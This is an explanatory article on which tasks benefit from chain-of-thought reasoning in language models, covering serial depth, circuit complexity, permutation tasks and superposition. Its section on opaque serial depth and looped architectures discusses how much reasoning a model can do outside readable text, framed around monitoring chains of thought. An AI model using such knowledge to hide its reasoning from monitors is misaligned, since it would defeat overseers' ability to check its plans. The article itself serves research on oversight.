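# Which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought, and whether the benefit depends on steps that build on one another

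## How a model computes with and without written steps

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It can give a *direct answer* to a question, with no reasoning written first, or it can write out some reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*, and the model can read it while producing the final answer. Chains of thought greatly improve accuracy on some kinds of task, such as multi-step arithmetic, but barely improve it on others. A natural guess is that the tasks that benefit are those whose steps build on one another. Testing that guess requires some idea of what a model can compute without writing anything, and of what the writing adds.

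In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, a model wrote that 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1, and then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones at adding nine- and ten-digit numbers, while models without a scratchpad failed completely. A scratchpad also raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy on evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. The scratchpad did not always help. When models were trained to predict the output of Python programs from only 374 examples, one that traced each program line by line solved 5.1% of the tasks, and one that answered directly solved 10.3%. With some 17,000 more programs in the training set, the tracing model reached 17.3% and the direct one fell to 5.1%.

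Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* reports that in 2022 a team at Google got a similar effect without extra training by asking for step-by-step solutions. Their prompts contained worked examples. Another group found that year that one all-purpose sentence, "Let's think step by step", helped on many problems, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Since 2024 developers have also trained models to write reasoning that helps solve hard problems. In *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) describes existing frontier models as writing their ideas down in English.

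### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models (*Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer works on *tokens*, which can be words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Each token's place in the text is its *token position*. If every symbol in "(7 + 5) × 3 − 4 =" counts as one token, the question fills ten positions.

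At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the *activation vector*. At first this vector encodes only the token and its position. It then passes through a fixed stack of *layers*, each of which performs two operations. *Attention* brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, giving more weight to those that appear relevant. A small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) then processes each position's vector separately. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers on the inner workings of these models, explains that both operations read from the vector and add their results to it instead of overwriting it. All the layers therefore share one vector at each position, and everything the model has computed there has to fit into it.

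After the top layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks a token. One run through the layers is called a *forward pass*. The program appends the chosen token to the text and starts another pass to get the next one.

Within a layer, a transformer can process all the positions of an existing text at the same time. This makes transformers quick to train, because in training the whole text already exists. But every pass uses the same number of layers, so a model cannot spend more layers on a harder problem in one pass. Nye and colleagues gave this as a reason why models struggled with algorithms.

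### One sum, answered two ways

To answer (7 + 5) × 3 − 4 without writing any steps, the model must produce 32 in the forward pass at the "=" position. Attention has to carry the numbers to that position, and the model has to get from them to 32 by the end of the top layer, either through 12 and 36 or by some other route.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied how this happens for simpler sums of the form A + B + C. They cut off most of the attention between positions in Llama-3-8B, a small open model with 32 layers. For roughly the first half of the layers, no position received information about the numbers at other positions. The last position then attended to the others in only two layers and finished the calculation alone. The restricted model still got 99.5% of the sums that the intact model got right, so the model didn't need to work out A + B at the position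 of B before adding C. However, three numbers can be added in a single step, so the finding may not apply to sums whose operations must be done in a fixed order.

Direct answers of this kind are often accurate but sometimes surprisingly inaccurate. The intact Llama-3-8B scored 99.4% on A + B + C but 29.6% on A − B + C. Both have the same number of operations, so a shortage of layers is a poor explanation for the gap. The closely related Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.7% on A − B + C. Longer chains are harder. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that models of about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve multi-step additions and subtractions without written steps unless they had special training, while a model ten times larger solved more than half of the five-step problems.

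When the model writes out 7 + 5 = 12, 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 4 = 32, no single pass has to do more than one operation. The pass that produces "12" needs only the 7, the 5 and the plus sign. The 12 is then a token in the text, so the pass that produces "36" can start from it.

Models do seem to work this way when they write steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a value from the model's activations. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe recovered the value of A in 17.9% of cases, not much better than guessing among ten digits, and the value of B, which needs only one addition, in about half. Once the model was writing, both figures came close to 100%. A linear probe can miss a value that the activations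 encode nonlinearly, so the low early figures do not prove that the model had computed nothing. But a second experiment also suggests that the model computes the answer as it writes. Altering the activations in the written part could change the final answer, while altering those in the question part did not.

A cruder intervention is to edit the written steps themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tests this on multi-digit multiplication and on dynamic programming, a method that builds an answer from a table of smaller results. When the experimenters replaced a written intermediate value with a false one, the models calculated the later steps from the false value rather than from the earlier steps. In the running example, changing the written 12 to 13 would produce 39 and then 35. Removing the words around the intermediate values did not hurt performance,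 which suggests that on these tasks the benefit comes from the values.

### Two channels between positions

Information can pass from an earlier position to a later one in two ways. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write them down compactly. Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the activation vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, in a model with $L$ layers. Then:

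$$\text{attention:}\quad h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

$$\text{written token:}\quad h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability distribution over next tokens and $x_{i+1}$ is the token that the program picks.

Through attention, a layer can use results that lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not results from its own layer or higher ones. A chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before can therefore cross any number of positions, but each move between positions takes it up a layer, so it ends after $L$ layers. The length of the longest such chain is the model's *serial depth*. Adding positions allows more computation in parallel but does not increase this depth.

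Writing a token lets the model feed an intermediate result back in at the first layer. If a model with 32 layers has worked out 7 + 5 = 12 only after layer 20, a later position can pick up that result through attention at layer 21 at the earliest, which leaves 12 layers for the multiplication and the subtraction. If the model writes "12", the next position receives the number as input and can use all 32 layers. With $n$ written tokens before the answer, the longest path grows from $L$ layers to as many as $(n+1)L$. The three written steps above take 16 tokens before the final answer, 32, so the maximum rises from 32 layers to 544. Most of that added depth isn't needed, because the tokens that matter are the intermediate results, 12 and 36, and copying a multiplication sign takes little computation.

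This second channel is very narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, whereas an activation vector contains thousands of numbers. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes a trade-off in which each written token gives an intermediate result a lasting place, but only in compressed form. Compression loses nothing when the result is "12", but it may lose a lot when the result is a half-formed plan or a set of alternatives that the model has not yet chosen between.

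Tirosh and colleagues tested how much the downward route matters by widening it. They trained models to follow a series of shuffles of five objects and report the final arrangement. An ordinary two-layer transformer solved series of up to six shuffles but performed at chance on series of twelve. They then added a connection that carried information from the top layer at each position to the bottom layer at the next, which also added a few parameters, and trained the new model one position at a time for the same number of steps. It solved every length in the training range, up to sixteen. Both models had attention across the whole series, so attention alone was not enough for the longer series. The models were tiny and the task is theoretically hard for them, so the result is little evidence of how often everyday questions run into the same limit.

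Counting layers is a rough way to measure depth, because each layer contains many elementary operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the elementary operations along the longest path instead, allowing each at most two inputs. Their upper bounds for one pass through Google's Gemma 3 models run from 4,490 for the smallest they measured to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximation for a standard transformer:

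$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the activation vector and $S$ the number of positions. The formula slightly corrects the statement that extra positions add no depth. Attention has to sum over all of them, and a sum of $S$ terms takes about $\log_2 S$ rounds. The correction is small: for $d = 4{,}096$, going from a thousand positions to a million raises the bracket from 75 to 85. Sheffield and colleagues also found that depth per pass in open models follows the layer count closely and has grown slowly over the years. Developers have obtained additional depth from longer written reasoning.

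Some newer designs work differently. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which means that the model runs some of its layers repeatedly for the same token, making each pass deeper. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Astra passes no hidden state between positions beyond what an ordinary transformer passes, and OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* suggests that if a looped model shares stored vectors between its loops, results from higher layers might reach lower ones without any written token.

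### Serial and parallelizable work

Whether the extra depth is useful depends on the task. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but a group of helpers can finish in three rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. Work like this is *parallelizable*, meaning its parts can be done at the same time and combined in a few rounds.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others being filled first. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones. A clearer example from the paper is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which eight simple rules determine each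 row of on-off cells from the row before. Nobody knows a general method for finding the thousandth row without working through the rows in between, and most complexity theorists believe that no efficient shortcut exists. Tasks of this sort are called *inherently serial*. The label applies to the task in general, and Liu and colleagues point out that particular instances can still have shortcuts and that an approximate answer may be much easier to get.

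People may do a task one step at a time even when the task does not require it. The running example has three operations in a row, but 7 × 3 = 21 and 5 × 3 = 15 can be computed at the same time, which leaves the single sum 21 + 15 − 4. Much longer chains of this type can also be shortened by merging neighbouring operations ("triple it" and "subtract four" become one rule), and each round of merging halves the chain. Even the carrying in long addition can be done in parallel, as it is in computer chips. So the striking scratchpad results on addition do not establish that those models lacked serial depth.

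### Two explanations of the benefit

According to the *step-communication account*, written steps help because later steps use the results of earlier ones. The model writes a result as a token, which is fed into the first layer on the next pass so that the model can build on it. If this account is right, the gains should be largest on tasks that need more dependent operations in sequence than the model can perform in one pass. The content of the steps should also matter, as it did when experimenters swapped in a false value.

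According to the *interference-avoidance account*, computations that share one activation vector may disturb each other, and extra positions give each its own vector. Attention can then collect the results without returning them to lower layers. If so, written steps could also help on fully parallelizable tasks, and the words might hardly matter. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked the related question of whether the gains come from breaking a task into steps or merely from the additional computation that more tokens allow, and they tried replacing the reasoning with meaningless dots. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) gives a model additional parallel streams of computation without written text.

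Each name covers several explanations, and both accounts could be partly true, even of a single token. Writing "12" feeds the result back into the bottom layer, and it also means the final position doesn't have to compute that result along with everything else. Nye and colleagues described both kinds of advantage in 2021, writing that the model can compute for longer and no longer has to store every intermediate result in its activations. They added that turning a result into a definite token should stop small errors from building up.

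Another explanation, the *learnability account*, is that written steps make a solution easier to find in training, even when a direct solution exists. An early test did not support a simple version of this account, in which training on written steps helps a model answer directly later. Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. They found no significant benefit from the scratchpad stage, so the models needed to write out the steps when they answered.

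## The case that later steps need earlier results

According to the step-communication account, a model that answers in one forward pass must fail on some tasks once the problem is long enough, but the same model can succeed if it writes out steps. Researchers make this claim precise enough to check mathematically by comparing the model with a circuit.

### Circuits and their depth

A circuit in this sense is a network of simple logical operations, called gates. Each gate computes one bit from its input bits and passes it to later gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to the time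 a computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

A circuit accepts inputs of one length only. A method that works for every input length $n$ is therefore a family of circuits, and a *complexity class* groups tasks by how fast the size and depth of the family have to grow. In the definitions that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use, four classes matter most:

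- AC⁰ contains the tasks that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example as $n^2$ or $n^3$ but not as $2^n$.
- TC⁰ has the same limits but adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates make it possible to count.
- NC¹ allows gates with at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$.
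- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and that NC¹ is smaller than P, but neither has been proved.

### Why one forward pass stays shallow

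A transformer layer adds, multiplies and compares numbers. TC⁰ circuits can do this at a fixed depth, even when adding $n$ numbers at once, as attention does across $n$ positions. A model with $L$ layers therefore corresponds to a circuit about $L$ times as deep as the one for a single layer, and $L$ does not change after training. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so anything the model can compute in one pass is in TC⁰.

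Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list some tasks that transformers cannot solve without intermediate steps, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. These include simulating a finite-state machine and deciding whether a directed graph contains a path between two nodes.

The argument assumes that the model's numbers gain digits in proportion to $\log n$ as the input grows, which is enough to store a count or a position. Li and colleagues studied a stricter model, with a fixed number of digits and with rounding after every addition, as happens on real hardware. They proved that this model can compute only functions in AC⁰, so it cannot count once inputs are long enough. The 16-bit format that Llama 2 uses, for instance, has no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 positions.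 Li and colleagues left open whether the TC⁰ limit still holds with this kind of rounding when floating-point precision grows with the input.

### What written steps add

The central theorem of Li and colleagues is that $T$ written steps are enough to carry out any circuit with $T$ gates:

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side contains the tasks that circuits with about $T(n)$ gates can solve. The right side contains the tasks that a fixed-depth transformer can solve with about $T(n)$ written steps, activation vectors whose length grows only as $\log n$, and a fixed number of digits of precision.

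The proof constructs a model that writes one bit per gate, with the gates ordered so that each comes after the gates it depends on. The vector at each position stores what kind of gate comes next and which two earlier bits it needs. Attention fetches those two bits, and the small network in the layer combines them. Suppose the inputs are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, gate 3 is NOT $x_1$, and gate 4 is the AND of $x_2$ and gate 3. The model writes 1 for gate 3. On the next pass, it reads $x_2$ and the 1 it just wrote, and writes 1 for gate 4. Because every written bit returns to the bottom layer, a deeper circuit doesn't require a model with more layers.

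For models with a fixed number of digits, this proves without any conjecture that written steps make new tasks possible. For models whose precision grows, the same conclusion needs the assumption that some tasks with polynomial-size circuits lie outside TC⁰. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Its construction builds the circuit's wiring into the model, with a different model for each input length, and training may never find anything like it. The construction also uses one token for every gate, even for gates that could be computed in parallel, so the chain is long enough but may not be the shortest possible.

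Merrill and Sabharwal asked how the benefit depends on the number of steps. They compared the transformer with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and proved that a transformer can imitate $t$ steps of the machine by writing $t$ tokens. They also proved that a Turing machine can use roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps to imitate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens on an input of length $n$. Together these results bound how much computation a transformer can do with a chain of a given length.

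A logarithmic number of steps adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem on which it would help, and Li and colleagues proved that it leaves the model inside TC⁰ (or AC⁰, with a fixed number of digits). A model that writes $\log_2 n$ binary tokens can produce only $n$ different texts, so a wide, shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have produced.

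With a number of steps proportional to $n$, the model can recognize every *regular language*, meaning any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the input. Many kinds of bookkeeping are tasks of this type. About $n^2$ steps are enough to decide whether a network contains a route between two points, and with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P). These three results assume a slightly generalized form of the normalization that transformers use.

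Theorists know much less about how long a chain has to be. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reviews the few lower bounds that exist. In a simplified transformer where each attention head attends to a single position, multiplying two numbers and finding a median both take a number of steps proportional to $n$. TC⁰ circuits can multiply at a fixed depth, so multiplication needs a long chain here because of the simplified model's weakness. A model that lacks some other ability, such as counting, may need a long chain even for a task that isn't serial.

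### Following five shuffled objects

The standard test case for this theory is keeping track of five objects as someone shuffles them. A shuffle can be written as five numbers, each saying which place the object in that position comes from. Under "2 3 1 4 5", the first place receives the object that was second, the second place the one that was third, the third place the one that was first, and the last two stay put. Four shuffles in a row might go like this:

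| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | C B D E A |
| 5 2 3 4 1 | A B D E C |

When a model tracks five objects through a series of shuffles, it can write down the arrangement after each shuffle. It then needs only the latest arrangement and the next shuffle to continue. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a single token could represent each one. The work per step stays the same however long the series is, and the length of the chain grows in proportion to the number of shuffles.

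The steps don't have to be worked out one after another. The first two shuffles together are equivalent to the single shuffle 2 3 4 5 1, and the last two to 5 1 3 4 2. Two helpers can work these out at the same time, without knowing the arrangement the other has reached, and applying the two merged shuffles in turn gives A B D E C again. Each round of merging halves the number of shuffles, so a series of 1,024 takes ten rounds.

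Ten rounds are far fewer than 1,024, but the number still grows with the length of the series. A fixed number of rounds is enough for some sets of shuffles. If every shuffle moved the objects a few places around a circle, only the total number of places would matter, and a circuit with majority gates can compute that total in a fixed number of rounds. Unrestricted shuffles of five objects do not reduce to a total. Barrington proved in 1986 that they are as hard as anything in NC¹, because a fixed-depth circuit can translate any NC¹ task into the question of whether some series of shuffles returns five objects to their original order. A fixed-depth method for shuffles would therefore put all of NC¹ in TC⁰. Li and colleagues conclude that, unless the two classes are the same, a transformer cannot follow arbitrarily long series in one pass. It can follow them if it writes out a number of steps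 proportional to the length of the series.

### Trained models

To test whether these limits hold in practice, Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on four tasks, varying the number of layers and the length of the input. Each model trained for a million steps, with new examples at each step. When a model wrote a chain, they counted the problem as solved only if every token of the chain was correct.

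| Task | What the chain records | Parallel rounds that suffice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 7 | Running total | A fixed number | Shallow models could manage moderate lengths without a chain; with one they did much better on long inputs |
| Composing permutations of five objects | Running arrangement | About $\log_2 n$ | About 20% without a chain in most cases, which is chance; only models with a chain did well |
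| Squaring a number repeatedly, modulo a prime | Result of each squaring | As many as there are squarings, on a cryptographic assumption | Hard without a chain; one layer was enough with it |
| Finding the output of a logic circuit | Value of each gate | No general method with few rounds is known | A chain helped greatly, most of all in shallow models |

Training on chains gives a model more information about the task, which could explain the gains even if the added depth doesn't matter. Li and colleagues therefore trained other models on the same intermediate results, but as labels at the positions of the question, so the models could not read their own results back in. These models did better than models trained on final answers alone, but on the three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, they always did worse than models that wrote a chain. This is good evidence against the simplest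 learnability account, in which chains help only by providing more information during training. It does not exclude the possibility that short steps are easier to learn than a long computation, because the models with chains also had an easier function to learn at each position.

Two of the results fit the step-communication account less well than the others. Modular addition is parallelizable, so a lack of serial depth cannot be the reason chains helped on its long inputs. The squaring task is also easier than its use in cryptography suggests. Cryptographers assume there is no shortcut when the modulus is a product of two large primes unknown to the solver. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their modulus was a single prime below 1,000, and with a known prime $p$ one can first reduce the exponent $2^n$ modulo $p-1$, which takes about $\log n$ rounds.

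He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best average accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For multiplying a series of permutations from A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. Four-layer transformers that wrote the running product after each permutation solved the task at every length from 8 to 128. Models without a chain did well on short series, but their accuracy fell to the ceiling on longer ones. Models with more layers handled longer series before this happened. No model trained to write fewer steps than there were permutations in the series solved the task.

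They also prove that no shallow computation can produce, even approximately, a chain that lets a model exceed the ceiling. If a shallow circuit could write such a chain, running the circuit and then one last forward pass would be a shallow method that exceeds the ceiling, which is impossible by definition. The chain's tokens therefore have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. For tasks with a low ceiling, this is the strongest form of the step-communication account, and it holds however the model was trained.

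One experiment by He and colleagues calls for more caution. After a model had written its chain, they deleted the chain and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell to chance on every group of permutations they tried, including groups for which a shallow circuit could in principle do better than chance. Such a drop shows what the model has learned to rely on, which can be more than the task requires.

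### How serial is "inherently serial"?

Theorists use "inherently serial" in at least two senses. Li and colleagues apply it to any task outside TC⁰, which includes composing permutations of five objects if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The *Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu and colleagues, uses the term much more narrowly. It counts a task as parallel if the required depth grows no faster than some power of $\log n$. Composing permutations then counts as parallel, because ten rounds are enough to compose 1,024 of them.

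Finding the output of a logic circuit, known as the *circuit value problem*, is serial in both senses, as far as anyone knows. The problem is *P-complete*, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. It can require much more information to pass from one step to the next than the shuffles do. Two shuffles combine into one that is no larger than either, but a section in the middle of a circuit may depend on a hundred bits from earlier gates. A table summarizing that section in advance would need a row for each of the $2^{100}$ possible combinations.

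Liu and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a task is probably inherently serial if each of its steps depends on the ones before and takes constant time. Shuffles show that this rule can mislead, since their steps have exactly this form. A worked solution in which each line uses the previous one doesn't rule out a shallower solution to the same task.

For a model that answers in a single pass, the relevant boundary is TC⁰, because any growth in the depth a task requires eventually exceeds a fixed number of layers. A task outside TC⁰ may still be easy most of the time, since the inputs on which each shallow circuit fails could be a vanishing share of the total. He and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees of seriality. Every shallow circuit fails on at least some inputs of an *inherently serial* task, fails on a fixed fraction of inputs of an *average-case serial* task, and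 does no better than guessing on a *maximally serial* task. The depth added by written steps can make a large difference to a benchmark score only if the task is average-case or maximally serial.

Nearly all of this still depends on conjectures. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) shows that a transformer without written steps cannot follow a chain of links to its end, but it assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) still describes the larger classes that chains of thought reach only as "believed to be significantly more powerful" than TC⁰. The ceiling for A₅ also depends on the conjecture, because proving that TC⁰ circuits do no better than guessing on A₅ would also prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Few theorists expect the conjectures to be false, so this is a small weakness compared with the doubts about how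 often ordinary tasks resemble A₅.

### Depth, width and written steps compared

If serial depth is what a model lacks, then extra layers should help it far more than extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how fast each resource has to grow for a model to keep up with longer inputs. For any regular language, including the shuffles, this many layers are enough:

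$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

By this formula, 32 layers can handle series of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. If the number of layers stays fixed, the width has to grow faster than any polynomial in $n$, under the usual conjectures. Extra blank positions count as width here, and they do not let the model solve problems outside TC⁰ either. The number of written steps has to grow faster than $\log n$, and the known construction uses about $n$ steps.

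In an experiment on A₅, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million series of up to 1,024 permutations. They then recorded the longest series $n$ on which the best model of each shape was still at least 95% accurate. Two simple formulas fitted the results closely, one for models of width 512 with 6 to 24 layers, the other for six-layer models of varying width $w$:

$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$$

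According to the first formula, six layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers reach about 310. According to the second, doubling the width of a six-layer model adds only seven permutations. Reaching 310 by width alone would take vectors of about $2^{49}$ numbers. That figure extrapolates far beyond the tested widths of 128 to 1,024, but the contrast in growth is very clear within that range. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the theoretical formula, so on this task training found solutions nearly as good as the theory allows.

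Adding layers is thus more efficient than adding written steps, at least in theory. But developers choose the number of layers before training, and the model then runs all of them on every token, whereas it can write more steps for a harder question. Looped models, which repeat some layers, are meant to combine the advantages of both. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is a looped model that repeats a block of layers about $\log n$ times.

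### Opaque serial depth

For a particular model, theorists can use a number instead of a growth rate. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations a system can carry out without passing through something a person could read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it because developers monitor chains of thought for signs of bad behaviour. If a plan needs more dependent operations than fit into the opaque depth, some of the work has to pass through the written text. In an ordinary model, each token counts as readable, so the count restarts at every token and the opaque depth equals the depth of one forward pass.

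A network may do something simple in a roundabout way, so the definition takes the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, and all published figures are therefore upper bounds. They also depend on what counts as one operation. The bound of 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated is for the Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters. Sheffield and colleagues, at the research organization Redwood Research, obtained 1,954 for the same model. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and so can merge several operations into one. In their count, attention takes 45 operations in an ordinary layer of this model and the small network takes 28, which makes 73. The model has 22 such layers, four more that attend to the whole text and take 79 each, and a final stage of 32 that picks the token:

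$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

Sheffield and colleagues also narrowed "readable" to tokens that the model learned to use from human-understandable data and that nobody has since repurposed to carry another kind of information. A system that feeds its activation vectors back into the first layer for 1,000 steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000 by their measure. They estimate that depth will double only every three or four years if current training trends continue.

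A model can score high without having a great capacity for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because it repeats a small normalization procedure many times in each layer, which adds 12,200 operations in total. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing learned. Sheffield and colleagues regard its effect on the score as a flaw in their definition.

These figures are mixed evidence about which tasks need written steps. They confirm that depth per token has a firm limit and that long written reasoning goes far beyond it. But the limit is in the thousands, and a school arithmetic problem with eight dependent operations is far below it. A trained model may also use very little of the depth its architecture permits, and an upper bound doesn't show how much it uses.

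### From growing inputs to short problems

This leads to the most serious objection to the whole line of argument. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while benchmark questions are short. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, puts a number on the gap. The calculation uses a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which needs no conjecture. They proved that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot apply $L$ functions in sequence when

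$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in each layer, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the prompt. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the left side is 57,344. The theorem then guarantees failure only for prompts of at least $10^{10^{34.4}}$ tokens, a length that no physical system could store. The prompts in Kurtulush's benchmarks had between a hundred and a few thousand.

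On the shuffling tasks, though, trained models run out of depth at quite ordinary lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer models failed after about 23 permutations, and the two-layer transformer of Tirosh and colleagues was already at chance on twelve shuffles. A theorem with an astronomical threshold can therefore greatly overstate the length at which models fail in practice. But these were small models trained on a single task, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula a 32-layer model can handle 64 symbols.

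For everyday problems the evidence is less direct. Kurtulush compared direct answers with chains of thought in three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Within benchmarks, the accuracy of direct answers fell steadily as problems required more dependent steps, while accuracy with a chain stayed roughly level, as the step-communication account predicts. Kurtulush also assigned theoretical complexity classes to the benchmarks, but these labels are weaker evidence. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is labeled P-complete because the problems chain arithmetic operations, and Liu and colleagues similarly argue that such problems resemble the circuit value problem. But P-completeness is a property of problems that can grow without limit, and GSM8K problems have only two to eight steps, which a circuit of fixed depth can do. When Kurtulush had another language model label the individual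 questions, its labels also agreed poorly with those assigned to the benchmarks (a kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7).

He and colleagues also ran their deletion test on competition mathematics. On MATH-500 and AIME, open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when the chain was deleted before they answered. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as deleting the chain. The ceiling of these benchmarks is unknown, so the theory does not determine how large the loss had to be. When the models kept only the first part of the chain, their accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer, so much of the loss may come from removing a finished answer. The experiment shows that these models work out their answers in the chain, but not whether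 they could have learned to do so elsewhere.

Direct accuracy falls with each added step, but this also has more than one possible explanation. A problem with more steps needs more serial depth, but it also has more intermediate results. If the model cannot write these down, it has to keep them apart in the same activation vectors. On short problems, where the model has more layers than it needs, the difficulty of keeping them apart could cause the same decline.

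## The case that separate positions keep computations from disturbing each other

The interference-avoidance account blames this decline on crowding within a single activation vector. The argument starts from the way neural networks store information.

### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers describe an activation vector as a sum of *features*, which are properties such as "this text is in French" or "the carried digit is 1". Each feature has its own direction. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $w_i$, the vector is

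$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

The price of superposition is noise. To read a feature, a later layer can measure how far $h$ points along that feature's direction. In a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split such a reading into a signal and a remainder called cross-talk. For directions of length 1, it is

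$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

Features with the value zero add nothing to the sum, so the noise depends on how many other features are active. A model can therefore store many features as long as few are active together.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see the effect. If their directions point 120 degrees apart, any two of them have an overlap of −½, and the readings are:

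| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neural networks often set negative values to zero, an operation called a ReLU. When one feature is active, this removes the noise completely. When two are active, both register at half strength. When three are active, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as if none were active, so no later layer can recover the features.

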